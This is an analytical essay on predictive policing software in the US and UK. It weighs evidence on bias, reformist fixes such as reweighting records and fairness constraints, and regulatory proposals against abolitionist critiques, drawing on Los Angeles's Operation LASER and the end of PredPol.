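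A company could go further and close the code again. One of the developers warned the researchers that "you have to also be careful when you're giving it away", because a firm can make a private copy and build on it in secret. The Chicago code's MIT licence permits this. A copyleft licence would have made a secret commercial version harder to sell, because it requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes.

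The re-entry organiser wanted developers to answer for how others use open code, but an open-source licence cannot ensure that, because the usual definition of open source forbids restrictions on who may use the software or for what. The developer who didn't want police to allocate patrols directly by his algorithm could not write that restriction into the licence and still call the code open source. He could have kept the code private or published only the findings about arrests, but either choice would have made it harder for other researchers to check his work, which is a real drawback of the organiser's demand.

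### Reading CivicScape's code

In 2017 CivicScape, a company co-founded by a former Chicago police officer, became the first predictive policing firm to publish its code. It said that openness would build trust and invite criticism. In *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* (2025), Ciston, Mann and colleagues read part of the code line by line.

They concentrated on a passage of the code that handles calls to 311, Philadelphia's telephone line for non-emergency complaints. It marks calls about graffiti, illegal dumping, abandoned cars, broken street lights, rubbish collection and several other matters, then adds them up by area and hour. It leaves out calls about potholes and rats. Ciston and colleagues were particularly struck that it includes calls about street trees. They asked why a neighbour's call about an overgrown tree should help to identify an area that needs more police, when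 people who care about their trees are probably looking after the neighbourhood.

The code that Ciston and colleagues print suggests, however, that trees make no difference. The first step marks calls about trees, and the next step leaves them out when it adds up the complaints. Ciston and colleagues also write that the code gives every type of complaint equal weight. That is true of the overall total, but the code also counts each type separately, and the model could weight those counts differently.

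The mistake doesn't undermine their broader argument, since calls about street lights and rubbish are still included. Someone in Philadelphia who reported a broken lamp could have unknowingly added to the data that sent police to the street. The mistake also supports the case for publishing code, because anyone who reads the same lines can find it. CivicScape's notes show that it sensibly excluded minor drug offences because of the racial gap in marijuana arrests.

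Even so, Ciston and colleagues could not run the software. CivicScape had released none of the input data, and the published version was not the one its customers used. Ciston and colleagues call this "show code", which meets the definition of open source but does not let residents find out why an officer turned up on their street. Buying the necessary computing power would not have helped, because someone would have had to invent the missing data.

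Exemptions in public records law make the gaps hard to fill. Ciston and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Erik Bakke, describe exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act for trade secrets, personal privacy and law-enforcement techniques. State laws govern requests to local police, but courts tend to interpret them in line with the federal exemptions. A company's code can be exempt as a trade secret, and a police department's use of it can be exempt as a law-enforcement technique.

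The Plainfield check shows that, for a resident who wants to know whether a tool works, its code may be less important than other records, especially patrol logs. Sankin and Mattu did the check without PredPol's source code, using the leaked forecasts, the town's crime reports and enough patrol records to know which boxes to exclude. The Markup then published its own code and data so that others could repeat the calculation. An outsider with CivicScape's code could tell what kinds of complaint the software counted but not whether its forecasts came true. In Plainfield, Sankin and Mattu could test the forecasts but could not tell what the software counted.

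### A new name for PredPol

In April 2020, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol and announced a new approach called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which promised to measure results and "provide overall accountability". PredPol soon changed its name to Geolitica. Its slogan changed from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argues that the data going in, the processing and the policing that comes out stayed the same, and that words such as "accountability" and "community" make these systems harder to dismantle.

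This fits the definition of co-option better than "evidence-based" does. Campaigners had demanded accountability from the police, and a police supplier adopted the word. The coalition also obtained emails written by Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who later spoke at the National Academies workshop. In 2019 he suggested to a deputy chief in Los Angeles that predictive policing should "pivot to a more police accountability focus". He also asked the maker of a rival product whether it had considered a version branded for accountability, which could work the same way and be "just pitched differently".

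The emails look bad, but they contain a reasonable idea. Software that logs how long officers spend in each box could show residents and city councils where the police go. A department that took the new slogan seriously would release those logs. But when The Markup asked departments for them, nearly all said they had none or that the logs weren't public.

The product had lost its reputation under both names, and Geolitica was due to close by the end of 2023. But that year SoundThinking, a larger firm that makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, began taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers.

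### The precedent of body-worn cameras

Communities had already called for officers to be held accountable after police killings, and cities responded by buying body-worn cameras. Ziosi and Pruss, citing earlier work, argue that police used those calls to justify larger budgets, and that officers learn to withhold or manipulate footage in their own favour. A camera makes an officer accountable only if somebody outside the department can see the recording, just as a forecasting tool is open to scrutiny only if somebody can see the patrol logs.

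The coalition traces payments in Los Angeles, where the police hired the Policing Project, a non-profit at New York University, in 2017 to help write the rules for their cameras. Once the rules were in force, the department paid more than $36 million to Axon, which makes cameras and stores the footage. Axon also helps fund the Policing Project. Residents should have known about this conflict of interest when the project asked for their views. It doesn't show that the rules caused the purchase or that anyone wrote them to suit Axon. A department with cameras is also better off with rules than without them.

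In another case, the Los Angeles police invited Brian Hofer, who runs a group that promotes laws on police surveillance, to present his proposals. According to the coalition, the police included those proposals two months later in a request for $213 million in extra funding. The essay doesn't break down that figure, so it is unclear how much would have paid for oversight.

### Should critics give up the labels?

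Defenders of evaluation can answer that it has helped end the use of some of these tools. Ziosi and Pruss themselves write that Chicago dropped the heat list after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and biased. In Los Angeles, an internal review in 2019 found too little data to say whether PredPol reduced crime, and the police dropped it the following year. Campaigners, bad publicity and cost also played a part in such decisions, and Chicago kept the heat list for three years after RAND published its evaluation. But that evaluation gave O'Neil, who until then had only a suspicion about the list, a finding that the police could not dismiss as a campaigner's opinion.

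Open code has a similar defence. Because CivicScape's code was public, Ciston and colleagues could discover which complaints it counted, and anyone can see where they went wrong. Critics who attack "open source" as marketing should therefore be careful not to make it easier for companies to publish nothing.

The best response to false claims that a tool is "evidence-based" or "open source" may be to hold the tool to those standards. A city could refuse to call a tool evidence-based until someone other than the seller had compared it with the department's own crime map, and refuse to call it open until the patrol logs were public. Enforcing this would be difficult, though. The trial in Shreveport, a medium-sized city, was too small to give a clear answer, and even Philadelphia, which is much larger, had too few violent crimes in the forecast squares. Most American police departments are smaller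 than either, so none of them could test alone whether a tool reduces crime by something like 7 per cent. They would need to run a joint trial using the same tactics, and few have shown any interest in doing so.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejects the evidence-based standard itself. It objects to "experimenting on our communities" and regards the search for a properly measured form of police surveillance as part of the problem. On that view, a well-run trial would be worse than a bad one, because a good result would be harder to argue with. Lee, Bradford and Posch start from a very different position, but they also think proof of effectiveness would not settle whether police should have the tool. It would only start the discussion, they argue, because the public might still decide that the loss of privacy was too great. But if a forecasting tool did pass a well-run trial, critics would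 have to stop calling "evidence-based" a false label and argue against the tool on other grounds.

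## The reformist answer: measure the bias and reduce it

Reformers accept much of the evidence against forecasting tools but think it can be used to improve them. If researchers can show that models send patrols to the wrong streets, someone can use the same measurements to correct the models. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler, in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, writes that "we can adjust them to suit our objectives", as long as we first define what we mean by fair.

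### The case for keeping a tool

Few cities are about to abolish their police, and those with police must decide every day where to send them. The software is spreading in Britain. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), an article for the civil-liberties group Liberty, cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. *Police.AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes predictive analytics as a rapidly expanding use of AI that several forces have already adopted. On the reformist view, critics who will discuss only abolition leave the design of the tools to the police and the companies that sell them.

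Without software, a sergeant or an analyst makes the forecast, and people have biases too. One academic told Ziosi and Pruss that people give too much weight to old criminal records, while an algorithm could have a "built-in decay mechanism" that makes old entries count for less. A programmer can set the rate of decay and an outsider can check it, but nobody can set or check how a sergeant's memory weighs an old record.

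The evidence for this comparison is moderately good. In Los Angeles, the racial mix of arrests was much the same whether software or analysts chose the boxes. In the Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues tried eight combinations of patrol numbers, crime types and reporting. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of them, and in six it came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods the same police presence relative to their crime. But the simulation compared it with simple statistical maps, not with human judgement.

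People can also improve without software. In *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland’s Police Reform Offers New Hope*, the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt (2026) reports that stops of Black civilians in Oakland fell by 43 per cent after the police introduced new policies and training. A before-and-after figure cannot show how much of the fall the changes caused. If they caused most of it, the result supports reform in general but weakens the argument that police need an algorithm to become fairer.

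### Changing the records

The simplest correction is to drop arrests and officers' own observations from the data and use only crimes that victims report. Stopping more people on one block then doesn't affect the next forecast. Victims in some neighbourhoods are still more likely to call the police than victims in others, which reformers can try to correct by weighting the reports. If half of burglary victims in one district call the police and a quarter do in another, 20 reports stand for 40 burglaries in the first district and 80 in the second.

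The weights require a survey of victims in each district, which researchers had for Bogotá. Semsar and colleagues used national figures to estimate a single reporting rate of 40 per cent and applied it to the whole of Baltimore. A single rate cannot correct for differences in reporting between neighbourhoods.

Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the researchers behind PredPol, tested how much error a model can tolerate. He altered crime records to imitate officers who write up an offence as more or less serious than it was, adding or removing between 2 and 20 per cent of the crimes. Removing crimes noticeably changed the model's settings only when many were removed, but adding 10 per cent was enough. So inflated records may do more damage than missing ones. However, the experiment measured changes in the model's settings, and residents would want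 to know how far the patrols moved.

### Correcting the urn

Victims' reports are little use for offences such as drug dealing, which people often don't report. Ensign and colleagues therefore keep the crimes that officers discover but count fewer of them. They model the records of two districts as an urn in which each ball is a recorded crime, and a random draw decides which district the officer visits. When the officer discovers a crime, they draw another ball and add one for the new crime only if the ball drawn belongs to the other district. The chance that a discovery is recorded therefore equals the other district's share of the records.

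Take the urn with 60 records from district A and 40 from district B, and suppose that a visit to either has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. The chance that a given day adds a record is the chance of a visit, times the chance of a crime, times the chance of counting it:

A: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024

B: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024

Without the last step, the figures would be 0.06 and 0.04, which would preserve the old split indefinitely. With it, the next record is equally likely to come from either district. A's expected share is 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent, after 100 new records, and 51 per cent after 900.

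The same thing happens from any starting point. If A's share of the records is *a* and the chances of finding a crime are *p* in A and *q* in B, the chances of adding a record are *a* × *p* × (1 − *a*) for A and (1 − *a*) × *q* × *a* for B. Both contain *a* × (1 − *a*), so the effect of past patrols cancels out and new records always arrive in the ratio *p* to *q*. If the chances of finding a crime are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B's share settles at about 52 per cent, which is correct, instead of rising towards 100. B also draws level with A after about 420 new records on average, compared with typically nearly 7,000 in the uncorrected urn.

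The method throws away about half of the discoveries in this example. Ensign and colleagues point out that the police could keep them all and give each one more weight the less often officers visit the area, so that a crime found in A counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, and a crime found in B as 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Survey statisticians have used this technique since the 1950s to correct for interviewing some groups more than others. Residents' reports don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

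Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol without changing the software, by filtering the records before feeding them in. They simulated a year of patrols in two areas of Oakland 300 times. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely from one run to the next. The corrected split stayed around the right level, although it was still noisy.

The correction removes the effect of where officers go but not of what they do there. Suppose crime is equal in both areas, but officers in A search twice as many people and so find twice as many offences per visit. The corrected urn will settle at two-thirds for A, because it treats what officers find as the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports do not track real crime.

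The correction also needs officers to visit every district sometimes. In the urn model, the less-recorded district still gets 40 per cent of visits. A product that sends officers only to its 20 highest-ranked boxes gives every other box no visits, so there are no discoveries there to weight. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Chapman and others in which crime was spread at random but patrols went only to the ten top-ranked areas. Hotspots appeared within 48 days, but did not form when the researchers removed the feedback. A department using the correction would have to send some patrols to places the software ranks low and record where officers actually went. Few of PredPol's customers could produce such logs. It may be possible to get this information without relying on the police, since other researchers have used footage from civilians' dashboard cameras to detect disparities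 in where officers are.

### Equal in what?

Another method leaves the records alone and limits how far the forecasts may differ between groups. Forecasting software normally learns by choosing the settings that fit past crimes best. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, add a penalty that grows with the gap between racial groups:

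score = fit to past crimes − (*w* × gap between groups)

If *w* is zero, the result is the ordinary model. As *w* rises, the model fits the data less well, but the gap gets smaller. *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025) adds a similar penalty to a model that scores people rather than places.

In a hypothetical city that is half Latino, software picks 20 boxes a night for police to patrol, and 14 of them are in Latino areas. Limiting Latino areas to 12 boxes would replace the two least risky of those 14 with the two riskiest unpicked boxes elsewhere. If the old boxes each had a 0.4 per cent chance of a burglary that night and the new ones 0.3 per cent, the number of burglaries in the patrolled boxes would fall by less than one a year. A limit of 10 would lower it further, because each additional swap would drop a riskier box and add a less risky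 one. Someone has to decide how low to set the limit. PredPol chose not to set one, although its founders had a more even but less accurate version for Indianapolis.

It is harder to decide which gap to close. Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, one has 60 burglaries and the other 40, and the city has ten patrols. Giving each district five patrols is equal per resident, but the first then has one patrol for every 12 burglaries and the second has one for every eight. Giving the first district six and the second four is equal per burglary, but it puts more police on the first district's residents, most of whom have committed no burglary. No division satisfies both standards unless the crime rates are the same. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) states that a general version of this can be proved for risk forecasts: the usual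 definitions of group fairness mostly cannot all hold at once, and nobody can maximise accuracy and fairness together. The paper describes the result as a "contentious stalemate".

Semsar and colleagues found no correlation between racial fairness and accuracy across their simulations. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns a model that is already as accurate as it can be, so any binding fairness limit must reduce its accuracy. A city using a poor method may be able to switch to one that is both fairer and more accurate, and face the trade-off only later.

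A fairness constraint can also produce a useless tool. In *New paper*, Wheeler recounts that he and Gio Circo won money in a federal competition to forecast reoffending partly by skewing their results so that the model rated nobody as high risk. This met the competition's definition of fairness, and he warns that with such constraints "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for". The police equivalent would be to treat every neighbourhood equally by sending patrols to none of them, which some abolitionists would prefer to current policing.

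The developers of the 2022 Chicago algorithm wanted a city to allocate patrols by need. Ensign and colleagues make this precise by assuming that a district with a given share of the crime should get the same share of the police. They defend the assumption by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime, where a proportional allocation would stop them all, but no city is in that position. Under this rule, every patrol also counts as a benefit, which residents of heavily policed blocks dispute.

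Reformers could define need differently. The disparity in Chicago was in arrests per crime, and a city could respond by assigning more detectives to reported burglaries in poor areas, without adding street stops. It could also aim for equal response times to emergency calls.

Measuring any of these gaps requires accurate records. A researcher who works with system-impacted people told Ziosi and Pruss that several Louisiana agencies had targeted Latino people but marked them as white on tickets, and that similar things had happened in Connecticut, Los Angeles and San Francisco. An audit of stops that relied on such tickets would underestimate the gap.

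### Rules for the people who use the tool

Reformers also want rules, because better models don't stop a police force from using a bad one in secret. Liberty's 2026 petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, asks the British government for independent testing before police use any AI system on a community, continued monitoring, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Every AI-assisted decision would have a named person responsible for it and a record of how officers reached it. Anyone affected would have to be told and given enough information to challenge the decision. An independent regulator would enforce these rules.

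The demands arise from particular failures. In Bristol, the council and local police put data about more than 90 per cent of the population, including mental health records and free school meals data, into a database for building predictive models. According to Cardoso, the authorities quietly dropped two of the risk-scoring models after years of use, when the scores proved "not fit for operational use". Independent testing beforehand might have revealed this. The police said they had an ethics group to review such systems, but a 2023 records request showed it had never met, because no model had raised "potential ethical issues". In 2023, all the police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant promising transparent and accountable AI, but Cardoso says they have not kept it. She wants the government to make funding for new tools depend on proof that they are effective, safe and lawful.

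Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for new legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees, and concludes that Britain needs one general law and a regulator that can apply it to new technologies. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, proposes a central body that would include a citizens' panel and set mandatory standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic evidence. Some oversight is starting locally, as in Cambridgeshire, where a panel of independent experts is to scrutinise police use of AI (Elworthy, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, November 2026). National law is slower, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that the government had missed its deadline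 for answering a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the surveillance-oversight ordinance, which Oakland, Seattle, San Francisco and other cities have passed. Police must typically publish a policy for a surveillance technology and get the elected council's approval in public before they buy or use it, then report on it every year. Requiring approval first is valuable because an audit usually comes after a department has spent the money. Abolitionists object that a council's approval can make a tool harder to remove.

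All these safeguards create work. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, argues that New York's reforms have stalled partly because they "ask swamped public servants to do more". Federal monitors still find problems with police stops there, and a programme for diverting emergency calls fails to reach many eligible callers. Staff must review these activities more closely on top of their usual duties, and hiring enough people to do it would cost too much. Chohlas-Wood, who used to direct analytics for the New York police, sees technology as a way to make policing, prosecutions and jails fairer. Software that helped staff check police stops would avoid some of the objections to forecasting, because it would examine officers rather than residents. But an overstretched department may not have time to check the software's analysis of its stop reports.

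### The positions side by side

Correcting a model and regulating its use are both reformist, but they lead to different decisions, and only regulation gives outsiders a way to reject the model's use.

| | Correct the model | Regulate its use | Refuse the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the bias lie? | In the records and in where patrols go | Also in secret purchases, untested systems and officers who trust a score too much | In segregation and in policing itself, which the software passes on |
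| What is evidence of bias for? | Working out the size of the correction | Deciding whether police may use a system | Arguing for other ways to keep people safe |
| What counts as success? | Forecasts match real crime, or the gap between groups stays within a limit | People can find out about decisions and challenge them, and bad systems go | Fewer people stopped and jailed, and healthier neighbourhoods |
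| Who decides? | Developers and police | Lawmakers, a regulator and the courts | The people affected |
| Is "do not build it" a possible answer? | Rarely, since a biased tool goes back for adjustment | Police may be barred from using it if it fails a test or loses a vote | Yes, and it is the usual answer |

A group can hold more than one of these positions. Amnesty International UK wants governments to ban predictive policing, but asks for transparency and ways to challenge decisions in the meantime. The Safety Not Surveillance coalition calls for a ban on predictive and risk-assessment systems in policing and immigration, and for safeguards on every other police use of AI (Statewatch, *Research for the Safety Not Surveillance coalition*).

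Liberty has changed its demands. Liberty (2019) said that British police "must end" their use of predictive mapping and individual risk assessment, and should at least make full disclosure. Under its 2026 list, police could keep using a system that passed every test. But the petition still calls predictive policing algorithms "discriminatory", so Liberty may expect few of them to pass.

### What a corrected tool would answer

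Suppose Chicago's police adopted a burglary forecast with all of these corrections. It would use victims' reports weighted by a local survey, discount officers' own discoveries and limit the gap between groups. The council would vote on it first, an independent body would test it, and the police would publish their patrol logs.

This would answer the objection to feedback loops, provided officers also patrolled some low-ranked areas. It would also largely answer the complaints about labels. A tool that had passed an independent trial could fairly be called "evidence-based", and published logs would let outsiders see how the police used the open code.

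The tool would only partly overcome the objection that it burdens some groups more than others. A limit can shrink the gap in patrols, but the city would still have to choose which gap to close, and officers could still make unfair stops even if patrols were fairly distributed. The right to challenge would help some people more than others. Corey Moses, whom a Los Angeles officer stopped for smoking at a time and place PredPol had flagged, could find out whether the forecast contributed to the stop. A neighbour who only sees more patrol cars would have no individual decision to challenge. The council vote would partly address the complaint that nobody in these neighbourhoods asked for the software, but a citywide majority could outvote the few districts that would get the patrols.

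Correcting the bias would not answer the structural objection, because a corrected forecast would not provide housing or clear criminal records. Nor would it answer the charge of institutional racism. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, whom Ziosi and Pruss cite, argues that predictive policing moves officers' discretion to stages of the work that the public sees less. An audit trail could make some of those stages visible, but officials would still decide what to do with the forecast. Correction might even strengthen the police's position, because the officer who said that "the data says that's where we need to be" would be harder to argue with if the data were clean.

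Ziosi and Pruss found in the Chicago interviews that people's views of the bias tended to follow their own relationship to the criminal legal system, but these views did not divide neatly between police and community. One re-entry organiser wanted residents to help create the algorithms, which is a reformist demand, though a stronger one than consultation. A developer of the tool did not want it to decide patrols directly. The police officer who feared that forecasting would keep his colleagues at their desks called policing "a social job", and correcting the bias would not address his worry.

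## The abolitionist argument: refuse the tools

Abolitionists would reject Chicago's burglary forecast even with every correction that reformers propose, partly because an independent trial, a council vote and public patrol logs would make the forecast harder to criticise and easier to fund. Their argument is about police reform in general, and forecasting software is one recent example.

### Why abolitionists reject repair

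Abolitionists start from the claim that policing causes harm even when it works normally. The organiser Mariame Kaba (2020), in *Yes, We Mean Literally Abolish the Police*, traces policing in the American South to the slave patrols that caught people who had escaped slavery. She argues that the police have been violent towards Black people in every era since, and that the only way to reduce police violence is to reduce contact between the police and the public.

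The history alone doesn't prove this, because institutions can change. The point about contact is stronger, since an officer can't search or shoot someone he never meets. But "only" goes too far, because if Oakland's new policies and training caused even half of the fall in stops of Black civilians there, a reform reduced contact.

Abolitionists also argue that reforms have tended to enlarge the police. Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, gives an example from the 1960s, when outrage at officers turning dogs and fire hoses on civil rights protesters helped to produce federal laws meant to modernise policing. The laws brought departments money and equipment for more militarised tactics. Body-worn cameras are the usual modern example. These cases show that reform can enlarge the police, but not how often it does.

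Abolitionists infer from this record that improving a tool keeps it in use longer. A department that repairs a biased forecast keeps the forecast, the data collection and the patrols, and can answer the next complaint by pointing to the repair. Abolitionists would rather abolish the tool and spend the money on housing, health care and education.

Reformers reply that without software, a sergeant makes the forecast and brings prejudices to it. Rahman, a lawyer who organises with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, agrees about the prejudices but concludes that policing itself should end. "What should police use instead of data?" he asks. He thinks that only the racism that data was supposed to replace would be left. His argument holds only for a city that is ready to do without patrols, because a city that cancels the software but keeps the patrols goes back to relying on the sergeant's forecasts.

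### A test for reforms

Critical Resistance, an organisation that campaigns against prisons and police, turned this reasoning into a test, which In These Times' *Beware of Police “Reforms” That Reinforce the Very System Killing Us* reproduces. Campaigners ask whether a proposed change would:

1. reduce police funding;
2. challenge the idea that police make people safer;
3. reduce the tools, tactics and technology that police have;
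4. reduce the scale of policing.

In a chart that applies the test, Critical Resistance (2022) answers "no" four times for body cameras. Its reasons are that they cost money, add a means of surveillance and suggest that policing keeps people safe when officers do it properly. The organisation also rejects extra training and the prosecution of officers who have killed people, because trials present these officers as exceptions and prison as justice. It supports a smaller police force, a cap on overtime, an end to paid leave for officers under investigation, and more spending on health, education and affordable housing.

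Kaba had published a similar checklist in Truthout in 2014, *Police “Reforms” You Should Always Oppose*. She tells readers to oppose any reform that is mainly about technology, partly because police are more likely to use the technology against the public than the public is to use it against police.

The corrected Chicago forecast would fail all four questions. The reporting survey and the trial would cost money, the police would gain a better tool, and a good result would strengthen the belief that patrols keep people safe. Cancelling a forecasting contract by itself clearly passes only the third question, because the police could spend the savings on officers.

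The test is easy to apply, but it is about the size and standing of the police, not what happens to residents. Oakland's training would fail it even if the training was why officers stopped fewer Black people. Abolitionists also disagree about particular measures. Critical Resistance rejects civilian review boards, arguing that no board has won real power over police tools in more than 50 years of campaigning. Kaba's list includes elected boards that can investigate and fire officers, although she has serious reservations about them.

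### How Operation LASER worked

Abolitionists' best claim to a victory over predictive policing is in Los Angeles. The police there launched Operation LASER in September 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 areas, and had extended it to 16 areas by 2018. The name stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared removing repeat offenders to removing a tumour with laser surgery.

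The fullest account of the programme comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2019), in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. Police analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone, then gave points to the people they picked out. Under the original rules a person received:

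- 5 points for being a gang member;
- 5 points for being on parole or probation;
- 5 points for any past arrest with a handgun;
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record;
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years.

Staff told the auditors that a "quality" contact was one connected with a gun, but no document defined the term. The first four items were worth at most 20 points together, so any higher score had to include points for contacts with the police. A man on probation whom officers considered a gang member, and whom they had questioned seven times about gun incidents, would have had 17 points. An eighth interview would have raised his score to 18, even if he had done nothing. In 2017 the department changed the rules to give five points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the past two years. The new rules still included no instructions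 for analysts on arrests that never led to a conviction.

The 12 people with the most points in each area became its "chronic offenders". Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car. The approved wording stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin was no reason to stop them, but one area's version told officers to stop the person. Commanders could then have officers send the person a letter, check their parole compliance or knock on their door.

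The other half of the programme focused on places. Analysts mapped gun-related crime, drew boxes around the densest clusters, and kept each box as a "LASER zone" for at least nine months. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time on duty there. They also picked out "anchor points", such as particular shops, that they connected with the crimes. There were 40 zones by December 2018. People added up the points and chose the zones, using computers to store the records and draw the maps.

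### What the auditors found

The database held 637 people, and 112 of them had zero points. Rahman and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition take this to mean that about a fifth of the people whom police called chronic offenders had never been arrested. The auditors' explanation is that some areas ignored the points and took names from detectives or patrol officers, apparently without scoring them, so a person with zero points could still have had a long record. The finding is still damaging, because it means police listed people without applying the test that was supposed to justify listing them. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had one violent-crime arrest or none.

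Of the people on the active list, 31 per cent were Black and 53 per cent were Latino. The coalition's own count puts the Black share of those targeted at nearly half. Even 31 per cent is more than three times the Black share of the city's population. The auditors noted that the list roughly matched arrests for violent crime. That shows the list was consistent with other police work, but not that either was fair.

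They found less sign of harm to the people listed than the campaigners' language suggests. Almost 30 per cent had no recorded follow-up, and officers who went to check on someone's parole or make contact usually failed to find the person. But it was unclear whether about half of the recorded actions resulted from LASER, so the true effect may have been greater.

The police case for the programme was also weak. The research firm that helped to design LASER reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 to 16 in the programme's first full year. Between 2017 and 2018, however, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the zones and by 4 per cent outside them. Half the police hours recorded in the zones came from empty parked cars, many of them at police buildings inside a zone.

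The gravest accusation concerns the zones. According to Rahman, police killed at least six men and boys in or around them during six months of 2016. All were Black or Latino, four were teenagers, and officers shot four in the back. Nobody has shown that LASER caused these deaths. Police had drawn the zones around gun crime, so shootings might have been more common there anyway. The audit can't settle whether LASER played a part, because the auditors looked for serious uses of force only against people in the database. Mary Williams, the grandmother of one of the dead, did not blame the computer. She said police put the data into it and "the racism and the injustice comes from a person".

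### Records, study and a hearing

The coalition, a volunteer group based in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles, began work the year LASER started. It requested police records and sued when the department withheld them, and its members studied the documents together. At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Rahman stressed that people without professional qualifications had led the campaign. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (National Academies, 2025) records his view that this disproves the assumption that predictive policing is too complex for the people it affects to understand. The group's 2018 report on the programmes deliberately did not ask for more transparency or oversight, according to Community Resource Hub.

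In July 2018 the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the local ACLU spoke. Three weeks later the commission ordered the audit. The department stopped issuing its lists that August, but the public didn't find out until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

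The auditors recommended tighter rules for choosing people, better records and central supervision, rather than an end to LASER. The department was already planning a new version of the list that would let people find out they were on it and appeal. Reformers elsewhere ask for similar changes. But the police chief ended LASER on 10 April 2019, the day after commissioners questioned the programmes at a hearing.

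This is good evidence for the abolitionist claim about repair, since the audit on its own would probably have led to a better list. But campaigners also benefited from oversight. The commission that ordered the audit is the kind of body abolitionists dismiss, yet its inspector general gave them the figure of 112 that they still quote. In Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing*, members explain that they attend the commission's meetings to protest and to watch the police leadership, not to help improve policy. That position is consistent, but it depends on the commission holding meetings they can attend.

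### Why the police stopped

The police said they ended LASER because of problems with its data. "It was inconsistent," their chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. "We're pulling back." Officials also gave the campaign some of the credit. The chief, Michel Moore, told the commission that the programmes had helped to produce the lowest crime rates in years, but he also cited criticism and doubts about their fairness, according to ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*. One commissioner thanked the community members who had raised concerns.

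The police did not credit the coalition with the end of PredPol a year later. In a memo of 15 April 2020 quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore blamed the pandemic and an immediate freeze on new contracts. He also said the software was going to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The auditors had found in 2019 that the company was supplying it free, so this must have been a new or expected bill. Hamid Khan, a coordinator of the coalition, told BuzzFeed News that the decision was the result of organising. Six months earlier, the group had got 450 academics to sign a letter rejecting the thinking behind the algorithm.

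Both explanations can be true. A department that has to cut spending quickly will start with what is hardest to defend, and the campaign had made PredPol hard to defend. The police were also not giving up much. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol's boxes, and about three-quarters of them lasted less than a minute.

Ending the programmes freed little money. LASER had spent about $900,000 in federal grants over eight years, nearly half of which went to the research firm. The victory was small by the fourth premise of the abolitionist argument, that the savings should pay for housing and health. Data-driven policing also continued under its new "community-focused" name.

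### "Counterinsurgency"

The coalition criticizes reformers most harshly. In the 1950s and 1960s, the FBI infiltrated and discredited radical groups. The coalition argues that police have rarely needed such tactics since non-profits multiplied in the 1970s, because they can work with professional reformers instead. In its view, these reformers turn public anger into proposals that the state can accept and draw activists into official procedures. It calls this a form of "counterinsurgency", the military term for suppressing a rebellion.

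Its evidence is mostly correspondence and funding ties. In 2015 the director of police practices at the local ACLU sent a draft surveillance law to a Los Angeles deputy chief and asked whether he had any concerns. The coalition says residents were contacted only later, to ask them to sign on. In 2020 the founder of the Policing Project, which Axon helps to fund, offered to help police "overcome the negative perceptions of tech".

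These documents show that some reformers were closer to the police than to the people under surveillance, but not that they meant to weaken a movement. People who want to pass a law usually talk to the agency that will have to follow it. The ACLU of Southern California also joined the coalition and more than two dozen other groups in rejecting a police plan for a community advisory board on technology. "Counterinsurgency" is therefore a poor description of the reformers' motives, though it may still describe the effects of their laws.

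### The objection to oversight ordinances

Those laws are the surveillance-oversight ordinances that more than 20 American jurisdictions now have. The ACLU promotes a model bill for them and is itself critical of surveillance. In its *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* campaign, it describes many poor neighbourhoods as "open air prisons".

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition helped defeat a Los Angeles ordinance in 2017 and a California bill. Its *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) calls such laws "surveillance bureaucracy" and argues that they turn opposition into paperwork. Under New York's version, the POST Act, the police write the policy and the public has 45 days to comment, but nobody can make the police change anything. The coalition wants outright bans. A council vote would not satisfy it either, because the police could then say that the community had approved the tool.

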